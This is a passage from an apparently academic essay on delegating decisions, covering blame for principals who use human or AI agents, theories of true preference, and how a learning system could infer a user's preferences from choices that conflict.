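Self-image and shared causal responsibility are harder to tell apart. Principals who used agents in Hamman and colleagues' experiments reported feeling less responsible than direct givers and rated their own behaviour as fairer, although their recipients got less. As Bartling and Fischbacher describe the explanation for this result, the principal feels less responsible and the agent feels that he is only carrying out orders. If each thinks the decision was really the other's, perhaps neither feels responsible for most of it. The principals' answers look like evidence of shared responsibility,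 but a principal could also give them to justify herself after the fact and protect her self-image.

The experiments with machines give some support to the self-image explanation. People cheated more with a program that simply followed instructions than without one, which shouldn't have happened if they felt less responsible only because another person had decided something. The blunter labels on the dial reduced cheating, even though the machine's contribution stayed the same. These results aren't conclusive, because some participants may have misread the original labels, and others may have thought of the program as a partner in the decision.

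Bartling and Fischbacher also consider self-image as an explanation for the 17% of principals who delegated when nobody could punish them. These principals could have guaranteed themselves 9 points by choosing the unfair split, but they risked getting only 5 from a fair-minded agent. Perhaps they would have felt greedy choosing it themselves. But there were only six of them, and some may have delegated out of curiosity or indecision.

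When other people could retaliate, the wish to escape punishment raised delegation from 17% to 56%. This makes it risky to apply laboratory results to ordinary life. A principal who delegates in private may be avoiding an uncomfortable thought about herself, while a manager who hires consultants before announcing redundancies may mainly want the staff to be angry with someone else. Bartling and Fischbacher quote a crisis-management firm that advertised interim executives who would make unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the permanent leadership could start "untainted".

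### Blame when a machine decides

A principal who acts through an AI delegate can escape blame only if other people are willing to blame the machine, or at least to excuse her. Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment gives a first indication, because it let some principals delegate to a die. Recipients took 2.98 points from principals who let the die decide and got the unfair split, compared with 4.64 from principals in the same treatment who chose that split themselves. The reduction of about 36% was roughly half the reduction from delegating to a human agent. But a die can't intend anything, and everyone knew it would pick the unfair split 40% of the time. A language model gives reasons and reacts to instructions, so people may judge it more like a person.

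In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) measured what people consider acceptable when a language model divides money. In their first experiment, 1,153 people in the UK rated 11 ways of dividing £10 in a dictator game, from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". About half read that a person had made the division, and the rest read that a person had delegated it to a language model. Participants could earn a bonus for matching the most common rating in their group, so they had a reason to report what they thought others believed instead of their own opinion.

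Participants judged offers less appropriate when they came from the model, although the most common response did not change. The same norm therefore seems to apply, but somewhat more strictly. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect even small differences, so a statistically significant gap may still be small. Participants also rated the offer, not the principal, and they could disapprove of a model's stingy offer while blaming the model, its developer or nobody in particular.

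The ultimatum game comes closer to punishment, because a recipient who rejects an offer also takes away the principal's share. Niszczota and Antoniou found that people considered it more appropriate to reject an offer from a machine than one from a human. They cite experiments by Dvorak and colleagues and by Borthakur and colleagues in which recipients actually rejected unfair offers from AI more often. A principal who lets a model make a low offer may therefore lose more money than one who makes it herself. But people considered it just as acceptable for a machine to reject an offer as for a human, which suggests they did not object to machines in general.

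Blame also depends on what the machine recommended. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) tested this in an experiment with real money, reported in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* Some decision-makers received advice from an AI system or a person to be selfish or generous, and others received none. Evaluators could then pay to punish them. Compared with selfish people who had received no advice, evaluators punished those who had followed selfish advice less and those who had ignored generous advice more. The researchers had expected a human adviser to take more of the blame than an AI system, but the source of the advice made no difference to punishment.

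Evaluators considered selfish people more responsible when they had followed advice from an AI system than from a person, yet did not punish them more. Punishment is therefore an imperfect measure of responsibility, although Bartling and Fischbacher use it as one. The experiment also concerns advice, and a person who takes advice still makes the final choice, so she may find it harder to blame the machine than a principal whose AI delegate chooses for her. To measure how much an AI delegate reduces the principal's blame, researchers could put a language model in the agent's place in the Zurich game and compare the principal's punishment with the 1.31 points when a human agent decided and the 2.98 when a die did.

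If less blame falls on machines than on people, principals who worry about blame should prefer human help. Leib and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Aschauer and others in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility for their decisions preferred human advice to algorithmic advice. But in a study by Köbis and colleagues, participants choosing an agent for a die-roll task were more willing to use dishonest machines than dishonest people. The managers may have been thinking about colleagues who would hold them to account, while the online participants were accountable only to themselves. The two studies also differ in many other ways, including what was at stake and whether the machine advised or acted.

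## What could count as the principal's true preference

Suppose another principal, Maria, gives a stranger $2 out of $10 when she divides the money herself. When she has to use an agent, she can pick one who gives any whole number of dollars, but she always picks one who gives nothing. Her sense of responsibility may explain the difference, but we still wouldn't know which choice shows what she wants.

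*How are preferences revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) defines a person's normative preferences as those that represent her actual interests, which may differ from the preferences her choices reveal. Laibson (2010) illustrates the difference with workplace pensions in a typical American firm. After a year in the job, 40% of employees have joined the plan if they have to sign up unprompted, 50% if they only need to tick a box, 70% if the firm makes them choose and 90% if it enrols everyone who does not opt out. Employees' choices reveal a different preference under each arrangement, and Laibson asks which one is normative.

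When an employee saves for retirement, it matters little whether "actual interests" means her welfare or her wishes, because she wants roughly what is good for her. The distinction matters more for gifts. Maria would be richer if she gave nothing, but she may still want to give.

### Five accounts of the same two choices

| Account | Verdict on Maria |
| --- | --- |
| Every choice is valid in its own setting | She prefers to give $2 herself and nothing through an agent, and neither choice overrides the other |
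| The choice free of error counts | $2 if she misjudged her agent; undecided if she knew what he would do |
| The choice she would endorse on informed reflection counts | Whichever amount she would stand by, which her choices alone don't show |
| She values acting fairly as well as outcomes | One preference can produce both choices; $2 is the better guide if she regards the agent's decision as her own |
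| No preference exists apart from settings | There is no true amount to find |

**Every choice is valid in its own setting.** *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a standard that never overrules a person's choices. An apple is better for someone than a pear only if she never chooses the pear when she could have the apple. Maria has chosen to give $2 when she could have given nothing, and nothing when she could have given $2, so the standard can't rank these amounts. But she passed over $1 and $5 in both settings. If she would do so in every other setting too, $2 and nothing are both better for her than $1 or $5. A system that averaged her choices and gave $1 would then pick an amount that is worse by this standard than both of the amounts she chose.

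According to *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, this approach is attractive because it needs no assumptions about a person's underlying aims, which may be impossible to verify. But it does require deciding which features of a choice matter. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) explains that Bernheim and Rangel separate the objects a person chooses between from conditions that should be irrelevant, such as where a cafeteria displays the cake. Applying this to delegation requires deciding whether the use of an agent is such a condition. If it isn't, refusing the stranger and keeping an agent who refuses him are different options, and Maria's choices don't conflict.

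**The choice made without error counts.** Beshears and colleagues list five factors that make a gap between revealed and normative preferences more likely: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, third-party marketing, and trade-offs between the present and the future. Some of these could affect Maria's choice of agent. She may have kept the agent she started with because switching took effort, or believed an agent who promised to be generous. Bernheim and Rangel also allow an observer to discard choices made when something impaired a person's ability to take in information or act on it. If Maria thought her agent would give $2 and he gave nothing, we can discard her choice of agent and treat the $2 as her true preference.

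That mistake is easy to recognise, as when a household pays more than it needs to for exactly the same energy. Other inconsistencies don't show which choice is the mistake. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug wanted $7.12 to sell it. There seems to be no good reason for the value to double, but we still can't tell whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. If Maria knows what her agent will do, her case is more like the mug than the energy bill. Such cases are probably quite common, since giving stayed low in Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber's experiment even when agents announced their intentions.

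Choices made with more experience don't necessarily show a principal's true preference either. Beshears and colleagues, quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Revealed preferences* (2008), recommend giving more weight to choices people make after many periods of experience, because early choices are likely to be further from what is best for them. This would favour treating giving little as the true preference, since principals in Hamman and colleagues' experiment kept doing so after many rounds with agents. But practice helps people choose better when it teaches them something about the options. Someone who has spent half an hour watching agents give $1 has learned nothing new about what $2 would mean to the stranger, and may have got used to a lower norm. Beshears and colleagues also suggest combining the choices of many similar people, which cancels out random slips but not an influence that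 pushes most people in the same direction.

**The principal's true preference could be the choice she would endorse after informed reflection.** The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose work Infante and colleagues discuss, defines a preference as a ranking that takes into account everything the person considers relevant. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised "nudges", compare people's decisions with those they would make if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

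The statistician Leonard Savage went through this kind of reflection. He preferred a sure $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. But he also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000, and this combination violates his own theory of rational choice. He then pictured both decisions as draws from the same 100 lottery tickets. In each decision, the two options paid different amounts only if one of the first 11 tickets came up, so he concluded that the other 89 were irrelevant. Savage relied on his theory to decide what to ignore, but Maria has no such theory and would have to decide for herself whether it matters who divides the money.

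We could show Maria both choices and ask which she stands by. She might say she is ashamed of hiding behind the agent, which would favour the $2, or that she gave the $2 only because she felt cornered. Beshears and colleagues think such self-reports should carry some weight, because they reveal something about a person's goals and values. But answering puts her back in a situation where she is plainly responsible for her choice. If she gave the $2 to avoid looking selfish, she may say she stands by it for the same reason.

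**She values acting fairly as well as outcomes.** Maria's choices are inconsistent only if all she cares about is who ends up with how much. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, adapt a model by Battigalli and Dufwenberg in which a person dislikes giving an amount that differs from what she thinks the recipient expects:

satisfaction = money available − gift − *a* × (difference between the gift and the expected gift)

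The number *a* measures how much she minds. If Maria's *a* is 1.5 and she thinks the stranger expects $2, giving $2 is worth 10 − 2 = 8 to her and giving nothing is worth 10 − 1.5 × 2 = 7, so she gives. If she thinks he expects nothing once an agent is in charge, keeping everything is worth 10 and giving $2 is worth only 5, so she keeps it all. The same preference therefore leads to both choices.

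The model is about other people's expectations, but someone who values fairness might also hold herself to a standard that nobody else expects her to meet. Which choice shows what she wants then depends on whether she sees the agent's decision as her own. If she does, she broke her own standard by keeping the agent, and the $2 is a better guide to what she wants. If she sees it as his decision, both choices meet her standard. This account can explain almost any pair of choices by adding something else the person cares about, so it needs separate evidence that Maria cares about her own part in the result.

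**No preference exists apart from settings.** Infante and colleagues doubt that people have consistent preferences underneath their inconsistent choices. They imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect reasoning, information, memory and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. Infante and colleagues know of no argument that this information must make one option better overall. If it doesn't, SuperReasoner makes no mistake when he takes whichever is displayed more prominently. Similarly, Maria might know everything about what $2 means to her and to the stranger and still find no single right amount.

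Critics accuse economists who try to recover true preferences of assuming an "inner rational agent", an error-free chooser trapped inside a psychological shell. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the economists by distinguishing how well a person reasons from how well her attitudes fit together. An observer can look for a set of preferences that fit together without assuming that an inner agent has already worked them out. This answers the charge about psychology, but it doesn't help much in identifying Maria's true preference, because her choices would fit together if she gave $2 both herself and through the agent, and also if she gave nothing either way.

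*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* traces the disagreement to two principles for inferring normative preferences from behaviour. The first is that a person's true preference should not vary with the context. The second is consumer sovereignty, which means roughly that her own choices should count. Maria's choices vary with the context, so we can't apply the first principle without overruling one of them.

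The accounts disagree less when a principal has plainly misunderstood her agent. Even Infante and colleagues accept that people sometimes make clear mistakes, such as overpaying for energy. Cases in which she knew what the agent would do are harder.

### The argument that fairness is an illusion

Experiments on giving suggest an argument for disregarding Maria's $2 even then:

1. People give when they are clearly responsible for the result.
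2. They give less when responsibility is blurred, even though the outcomes stay the same.
3. A real concern for outcomes would not change with responsibility.
4. So they have no such concern.

Marginal Revolution similarly argues, in discussing moral wiggle room, that true preferences show only when nobody can single out an individual for condemnation. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* itself draws a more cautious conclusion, about many people rather than all, and about their main motive rather than their only one.

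Ordinary dictator games support the first step, but responsibility doesn't make everyone more generous. In interviews after experiments by Dana and colleagues, some participants said that a person ought to keep all $10 and that others expected it. Some people may therefore want to share but hold back for fear of looking foolish.

It is harder to show that people give less when responsibility is blurred but the outcomes stay the same, because most experiments also change the outcomes a little. For example, an agent may share more than his principal expected. Dana and colleagues came closer to a clean test with a private dictator game, in which 24 students at Carnegie Mellon University divided $10 with someone who would never learn of the game. Recipients got any money along with their payment for an earlier task and a note thanking them for their time. The average gift was $1.79, compared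 with $2.67 among 21 dictators whose recipients knew about the game. The difference is in the expected direction but could be due to chance (p = .18). Together with the larger effects in the wiggle room experiments, this result makes it plausible that people give less on average when only responsibility is blurred.

The argument fails at its third step. Maria's concern for the stranger might be the same in both settings, but her behaviour can still change if she also cares about her own part in the result. Suppose the stranger getting a first dollar is worth 70 cents to her, a second 60 cents and a third 45 cents. When she decides herself, she would also feel bad about refusing him any of these dollars, and avoiding that feeling is worth another 50 cents per dollar. Giving the first dollar is then worth $1.20 to her, the second $1.10 and the third 95 cents, so she gives two dollars and keeps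 the third. If using an agent removes the bad feeling, she gives nothing, because her concern for the stranger, though unchanged, makes giving a dollar worth at most 70 cents to her.

An experimenter could detect this concern by multiplying gifts. If he doubled whatever Maria gave up, the stranger would get two dollars for each dollar she gave. Those two dollars would be worth $1.30 to her, so she would give even through an agent. Someone with no concern for outcomes would still give nothing. Dana and colleagues suggest a similar game, with gifts multiplied by four, though their purpose is to make it clearer what people expect of each other.

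The evidence suggests that many people would give less if concern for the recipient were their only motive, but it doesn't show that they lack this concern. Even in the private game, 13 of the 24 dictators gave something, a quarter gave half, and about two thirds of the average gift remained. Some of those who gave may have wanted to look good to themselves or to the experimenters, who passed on the money. But they can't have been trying to meet the recipients' expectations, because the recipients had none.

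A dislike of being unfair is also a real preference. If Maria gives $2 because she doesn't want to be a person who refuses, her preference is about herself, and the stranger's gain is a side effect.

### The argument that delegation removes a safeguard

The opposite argument is that Maria's $2 shows her true preference. When she divides the money herself, she has to face what her choice does to the stranger, and this restrains her selfishness. Using an agent removes that restraint. On this view, her choice through the agent is a lapse from the considered choice she makes directly.

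If people saw the direct choice as a useful safeguard, we might expect them to accept it willingly. Dana and colleagues tested whether they would pay to escape it. Dictators first decided how to divide $10 with another student, who did not yet know about the game. The experimenters then unexpectedly offered each dictator $9 instead, with the recipient getting nothing and never learning there had been money to share. If she declined, the experimenters carried out her original decision and showed the recipient the instructions.

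A person who cares only about money should turn down this $9, because she could keep $10. One who also cares about the recipient should turn it down too, because she could keep $9 and give him the remaining $1.

| | Ordinary game, first study | Ordinary game, repeated | Private game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dictators | 40 | 21 | 24 |
| Planned to give something | 27 | 16 | 13 |
| Took the $9 | 11 (28%) | 9 (43%) | 1 (4%) |
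| Took the $9 after planning to give | 9 | 8 | 0 |

Across the two ordinary games, a third of dictators took the $9, including 17 of the 43 who had planned to give. Maria might take it too. In the model with an *a* of 1.5, she gets 8 from giving $2, 7 from keeping everything and 9 from leaving quietly. The model can also explain why three people who had planned to keep all $10 gave up a dollar to leave. Someone who thinks the recipient expects $5 and whose *a* is 0.5 gets 7.5 from keeping the money and 5 from sharing it equally, so she also prefers the $9.

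The private game helps rule out other explanations. People might have left because they wanted to escape responsibility, preferred not to have a choice, or thought the experimenters wanted them to accept. These reasons apply equally when the recipient knows nothing, yet only one person left the private game. Concern about what the recipient would think therefore seems to matter most. Anonymity doesn't remove this concern, because in an ordinary dictator game the recipient still knows that somebody had money to divide.

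Dana and colleagues compare this behaviour to crossing the street to avoid a beggar. They also describe a 1973 experiment by Samuel Gaertner in which an African American caller telephoned white liberals and conservatives. The caller claimed to have dialled the wrong number with his last dime, and asked them to ring for a tow truck. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to help if they heard the request, but also more likely to hang up before he could make it.

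*Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (DellaVigna, List and Malmendier, 2012) studied avoidance on a larger scale. In 2008, fundraisers went to 7,668 households in wealthy towns around Chicago, collecting for either a well-regarded local children's hospital or an out-of-state hurricane research centre that most residents didn't know. Some households had no warning. Others found a flyer on their door the day before with the hour of the visit, and some of these flyers had a box to tick if they did not want to be disturbed. People who enjoy giving should use the warning to be at home, while people who give under pressure should use it to stay away.

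Without a warning, about 41% of households opened the door. The plain flyer reduced this by 9%, and the flyer with a box reduced it by 23%. The plain flyer did not change how many households gave. The box reduced the share who gave by 28% for the hospital, from about 7%, and by 40% for the research centre, from about 5%. This drop came almost entirely from gifts of $10 or less. Only one household gave by post or online, so people who avoided the fundraisers were not just giving to these charities in another way.

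These figures adjust for differences between fundraisers, places and dates. The result is less certain for the hospital alone than for the two charities together. The adjusted fall in the share of households giving to the hospital is not statistically significant, and in the unadjusted data slightly more households gave to it with the box (7.9%) than without a warning (6.8%).

DellaVigna and colleagues also fitted a model in which saying no to a fundraiser is unpleasant and a small donation reduces the unpleasantness. They estimated that giving nothing felt as bad as losing $3.75 when the fundraiser collected for the hospital and $1.44 when she collected for the research centre. They also estimated that half of the donors would have preferred to avoid the visit. These estimates depend on the model, but Dana and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which some people give when asked but would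 rather not be asked.

Both studies suggest that a person's direct choice isn't always the considered one. The dictators who left had already thought about how to divide the money, and changed their minds only when offered a way out. But the offer came as a surprise, and they might later have regretted accepting it. In Chicago, people had a day to think, but ticking a box cost them nothing, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have paid to avoid the fundraiser. They may also have cared about other causes. In a survey DellaVigna and colleagues ran in the same area, people reported giving much more by post than at the door.

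Avoiding a safeguard also doesn't prove that a person rejects what it protects. Someone may put off weighing herself because she knows she would take the result seriously. Likewise, Maria might take the $9 and still think, on reflection, that she ought to have shared. Her exit would show that she dislikes being asked, and that her concern for the stranger was too weak to keep her in the game.

People who insist on deciding for themselves do not necessarily want the safeguard either. Most of Hamman and colleagues' principals took the decision back when they could, but in Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal's experiment, people who kept the decision shared less than agents did.

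The safeguard argument works better for some people than for others. Of the 61 dictators in the two ordinary games, 26 gave and stayed, 17 planned to give and left, 15 kept everything and stayed, and three planned to keep everything but still left. If Maria would turn down the $9 and also give in the private game, her $2 is probably a good guide to what she wants for the stranger. If she would take the $9, she gave most of the $2 to avoid disappointing him. We can't tell from the $2 alone which is true of her, because in each ordinary game those who left had planned to give about as much as those who stayed.

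### Why risk and lying can lead to different verdicts

In choices about risk, an outside fact, such as what the other person prefers, can sometimes show that a choice was a mistake. Anna valued a 50% chance of $10 at $3.50 for herself and acted as though it were worth $4.50 to a stranger. Suppose it is worth only $3 to him. Choosing for him between the gamble and a sure $4, she will take the gamble, although he would rather have the $4. Her $3.50 reflects her own taste and her $4.50 may be a wrong guess about his, so the two figures are not competing measures of her true preference. He is the principal here, so she could correct the mistake by asking him.

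The error account is therefore more useful for risk than for giving. Infante and colleagues describe Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin's method for choices under uncertainty. An economist infers a person's beliefs from the gambles she accepts, compares them with how often the events happen, and works out what she would have chosen if her beliefs had been right. One could correct Anna's belief about the stranger's taste in the same way, but no similar fact could show that giving $2 is right and giving nothing is a mistake.

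Even the stranger's own answers may conflict. Infante and colleagues discuss a proposal by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient using the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey about medical risks. The doctor would estimate how far the patient distorts probabilities and gives extra weight to losses, remove both effects, and choose based on the preferences that remain. This works only if the extra weight on losses is an error. If the patient really dreads getting worse more than he hopes to get better, the correction removes part of what he wants.

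A self-other difference can be deliberate rather than a wrong guess about what the other person wants. A trustee may know her client's taste for risk and still invest his savings more cautiously than either of them would invest their own, because she believes that trustees should be careful. To decide whether her caution is a mistake, we need to know her reason for it as well as how far her choice was from the one he would have made.

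Lying through a delegate may not involve a mistake about anyone's tastes. Consider someone who reports her die rolls honestly but sets a machine's dial to "maximize profit". If she thought the machine would report the true rolls, we can discard the setting as an error. But if she knew what it would do, she wanted the extra money and was willing to get it through false reports. We can't remove that wish as an error merely because it is unattractive. Infante and colleagues make a similar point about a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The limit may be good for the child, but the child's wish for chocolate is not a mistake.

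A person may still disown a wish that her choice reveals. If she knowingly chooses false reports on a dial labelled "profit" but would refuse them on Engelmann and colleagues' more explicit dial, the choice shows that she really wants the money, and the refusal shows that she also wants not to be a cheat.

A person who reports honestly may still want the money she could get by lying, but want even more not to lie. If she would reject the false reports on reflection, her honest choice is the better guide to what she wants overall. But if she would reject them only when someone was listening, she still prefers the money, and her honesty mainly shows what she is willing to be seen doing.

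## Inferring a preference from conflicting choices

A system that learns from its user's choices has to infer her preference even when those choices conflict. Theories of true preference disagree about which choice should count, but applying any of them requires knowing why the choices differ. If Anna gives less through an agent because she feels less responsible, she may care about the stranger as much as before. But if the reason is that she has stopped caring, a system that keeps sharing her money will be acting on a preference she no longer has.

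### A model of concern and responsibility

Suppose a principal has $10 and gives g dollars to a stranger. She wants money, but it bothers her to give less than half. She chooses g to make the following as large as possible:

10 − g − (rk/2)(5 − g)²

The first part, 10 − g, is the money she keeps. The rest is a moral cost, which grows with the square of the distance between g and $5, so giving nothing bothers her much more than falling $1 short of an equal split. The number k measures how much she cares about an equal split. The responsibility weight, r, is the share of the moral cost that she feels, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

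Giving another dollar costs her a dollar and lowers the moral cost at a rate of rk(5 − g). She does best to keep giving until the two are equal. Setting rk(5 − g) equal to 1 and solving for g gives

g = 5 − 1/(rk)

This holds if rk is at least 0.2. Below that, even the first cent she gives lowers the moral cost by less than a cent, so she gives nothing.

In the experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, people who divided the money themselves gave $2.32 on average. If they felt fully responsible, r was 1 and k was 1/(5 − 2.32), or about 0.37. When principals used agents, recipients got $1.11, which fits the model if rk is 1/(5 − 1.11), or about 0.26. Principals may have cared as much as before but felt only 69% responsible, or they may have felt fully responsible but cared less. They may also have stopped seeing $5 as the fair amount. Replacing the 5 in the formula with 3.79, with r and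 k unchanged, also gives $1.11.

| What changed when principals used agents | r | k | Amount that seems fair | Gift if they then decide for themselves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They felt less responsible | 0.69 | 0.37 | $5 | $2.32 |
| They cared less about an equal split | 1 | 0.26 | $5 | $1.11 |
| A smaller gift came to seem fair | 1 | 0.37 | $3.79 | $1.11 |

The last column assumes that people regain full responsibility when they take back the decision, and that nothing else changes back. In Hamman and colleagues' study, principals kept giving little when they decided for themselves again. This fits the lower two rows better than the first, though repetition alone could also explain it.

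An experimenter could detect a change in what seems fair to the principal by varying the price of giving, but could not tell whether she feels less responsible or cares less. Suppose the experimenter refunds half of every gift, so that a dollar for the stranger costs the principal 50 cents. Her best gift is then the fair amount minus 0.5/(rk). That is $2.45 if a smaller gift has come to seem fair, and $3.06 if she either feels less responsible or cares less. The last two cases lead to the same gift at any price because r and k affect her choice only through their product.

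These figures are an illustration, not an estimate of anyone's concern for others. Agents, not principals, chose the $1.11. The figures are also group averages, which may describe nobody. If half of the direct givers gave nothing and the other half gave $4.64, the average would still be $2.32, but k would be at most 0.2 for the first half and about 2.8 for the second. The assumption that direct givers feel fully responsible is only a convention. If their responsibility weight were 0.8 instead of 1, k would be 0.47 and the weight with an agent would be 0.55. Even if concern were the same with and without an agent, the data would determine only the ratio between the two weights.

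Individual choices can be even less informative. Anna gives $3 when she decides herself, so her k is 0.5 if she feels fully responsible. Her agent gives nothing. If we treat that as her choice, any responsibility weight from 0 to 0.4 would explain it.

### Why more observation is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a system could not solve this problem by watching Anna for longer, even if it knew exactly what she would do in every possible situation. They describe a person's behaviour as the result of a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it. The planner turns that reward function into behaviour, and includes all the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. The system has to work out both from the behaviour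 alone.

Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can always ignore the reward function and produce the observed behaviour. Anna's choices are therefore compatible with her wanting nothing and acting out of reflex, with her reasoning perfectly and wanting to give $3 in person and nothing through an agent, and with her wanting the opposite and getting every decision wrong.

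Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations, which is how scientists usually rule out absurd ones, doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the absurd ones need only a line or two more. A realistic explanation also has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, seemingly more for chocolate than for wine. Simplicity also can't rule out the explanation that Anna wants the opposite of what we think, because adding two minus signs to a program hardly lengthens it.

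This part of the argument is less certain than the theorem. It depends on using a reasonable programming language, and nobody has defined precisely what counts as reasonable. The claim that realistic explanations are longer is also a conjecture, which the researchers support with informal arguments.

A system may still be able to make a good guess about Anna, because the theorem also covers explanations that no sensible observer would consider. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. They conclude that people must share some assumptions that don't come from observation, and call these normative assumptions. The model of giving contains several. It assumes that Anna likes money, that unequal splits bother her, and that she picks the gift that suits her best. These assumptions rule out the absurd explanations but don't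 let us separate r from k. For that we need at least one more, such as the assumption that her concern for the stranger doesn't depend on who divides the money.

A poor assumption about how people choose can be worse than none if it makes a system confident in a wrong estimate. Many methods for learning preferences assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose what they prefer and otherwise make random errors. A system that used this assumption and ignored the difference between the two settings would treat Anna's conflicting choices as random variation around a single preferred amount between $0 and $3. Observing more of her choices would increase its confidence in that amount, even though she never gives it.

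### Changing responsibility while the payoffs stay the same

An experimenter can support the assumption of constant concern by changing only how responsible people are. *Estimating peoples’ dilution of responsibility through delegation* (Feess, 2024) is a registered plan for such an experiment, without results. A dictator and a stranger will each get £3 unless the dictator pays for a chance of a selfish split, which gives her £5 and the stranger £1. In one stage, her payment buys a 36% chance of the selfish split. In the other, it buys the right to have a randomly drawn participant from an earlier experiment decide, and she knows that 36% of those participants chose the selfish split. The money and the odds are the same in both stages, but the result depends on another person's choice only in the second. A price list measures the most she would pay in each stage.

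For example, suppose the selfish split would feel as bad to a dictator as losing £1.50. It earns her an extra £2, so it is worth 50p to her, and a 36% chance of it is worth 18p. If delegating lowers her responsibility weight to 0.69, the bad feeling shrinks to about £1.04, and the same chance is worth about 35p. An experimenter who saw her pay 18p and 35p could calculate both the £1.50 and the 0.69, provided she values a 36% chance of something at 36% of its worth and feels fully responsible in the first stage.

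The plan calls for 780 participants, half of whom start with each stage. The starting stage is assigned at random, so the two groups should care about recipients equally on average. If those who start with delegation pay more in their first decision, a difference in how much they care is unlikely to be the reason. Random assignment supports the assumption better than any number of extra choices from Anna's ordinary life, where the occasions on which she uses an agent may differ from the others in many ways.

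The comparison may still be imperfect, because telling dictators that 36% of earlier participants were selfish also tells them how common selfishness is, which could change what they consider fair. Dictators who would pay nothing in either stage also reveal only that their moral reluctance outweighs the £2 both times. An experimenter could improve the test by adding more levels of responsibility, such as a stage in which the selfish split needs the consent of two people who both pay for it, with the odds kept at 36%. If people paid more each time their part in the result became smaller, responsibility would be a more convincing explanation than some peculiarity of using an agent.

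Even if an observer knew the responsibility weight r precisely, she would still have to decide which choice to act on. If she thinks of delegation as an excuse, she would set r back to 1 and share $2.32 on the average principal's behalf. If she thinks the principal really is less responsible for the agent's decision, she would leave r at 0.69 and share $1.11.

### Choices that people know will train a machine

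A system that learns from its user may also affect what she does. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022), 161 students in Frankfurt each acted as a dictator, choosing 30 times between two ways of dividing points with another student. An algorithm then used the 30 choices to predict what the dictator would pick in a 31st game. The researchers paid out one of her 30 choices and the prediction, so the prediction counted for as much as all her own choices together. Dictators knew this from the start.

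The researchers varied who else the algorithm would affect and whether the dictator might end up in the recipient's position. The table's last column covers only games where one option was better for the dictator and the other was better for the recipient.

| What the algorithm would decide | Selfish choices, all games | Selfish choices, games with a conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A split for the current pair | 70% | 66% |
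| Also a split for a future pair | 71% | 68% |
| The same, with the dictator earning half of what the future dictator gets | 73% | 73% |
| The same, but with a 50% chance of earning half of what the future recipient gets instead | 59% | 48% |
| A split for the current pair only, with a 50% chance that the two swap payoffs | 64% | 58% |

Dictators who learned that their choices would teach an algorithm to divide money between a future pair became less selfish when they might get the recipient's share in that pair, but not when the pair were strangers. Part of this change was self-interest, because dictators could now gain from helping the recipient. Klockmann and colleagues calculate that this should have raised the weight on the recipient's payoff by 0.1. They estimate that the weight rose from −0.04 to 0.25 in games where the dictator had less than the recipient, and from 0.34 to 0.51 where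 she had more. Dictators therefore seem to have become more generous than self-interest required, and this difference survived a correction for the number of tests. The smaller gap between the last two rows mostly did not survive it.

The experiment assigned students to groups at random, so the groups should have had similar attitudes to sharing. But an algorithm would have learned from one group that people usually take the selfish option when interests conflict, and from another that they do so slightly less than half the time.

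Every dictator in this experiment trained an algorithm, so the experiment can't show how people behave when their choices aren't used for training. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) included a control group whose choices weren't. Its 213 online participants played 24 rounds of the ultimatum game as responders, accepting or rejecting offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Half the offers supposedly came from people and half from an AI system. About half the participants were told that their answers would train an AI system they would face in a later session, and a picture of a webcam reminded them of this in every round. They rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than the control group did (p = .01), a difference of roughly a third of a standard deviation. The two groups responded similarly to offers of $4 to $6.

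Participants might have rejected low offers to earn more later, since they expected to meet the machine again with more money at stake. In a second experiment, the researchers told some participants that only others would face the machine, and they also rejected more unfair offers. But rejecting an offer cost little. Participants received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so turning down $3 cost them at most 15 cents.

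*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) extended this to five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 participants each, according to the WashU news article *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. The researchers invited people back and told them that their answers would no longer train anything. Those who had trained a machine before continued to reject unfair offers more often. Treiman and colleagues think the behaviour had become a habit, but some people may have decided that rejecting such offers was right. Either way, switching off the training would not show a developer how these people behaved before it.

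In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants trained a machine to respond to offers that they or others would make later. Participants who expected to make those offers could profit from accepting low offers during training, because they would earn more immediately and teach the machine to accept low offers from them later. Participants still rejected unfair offers, which is evidence against the idea that people train machines mainly for their own profit.

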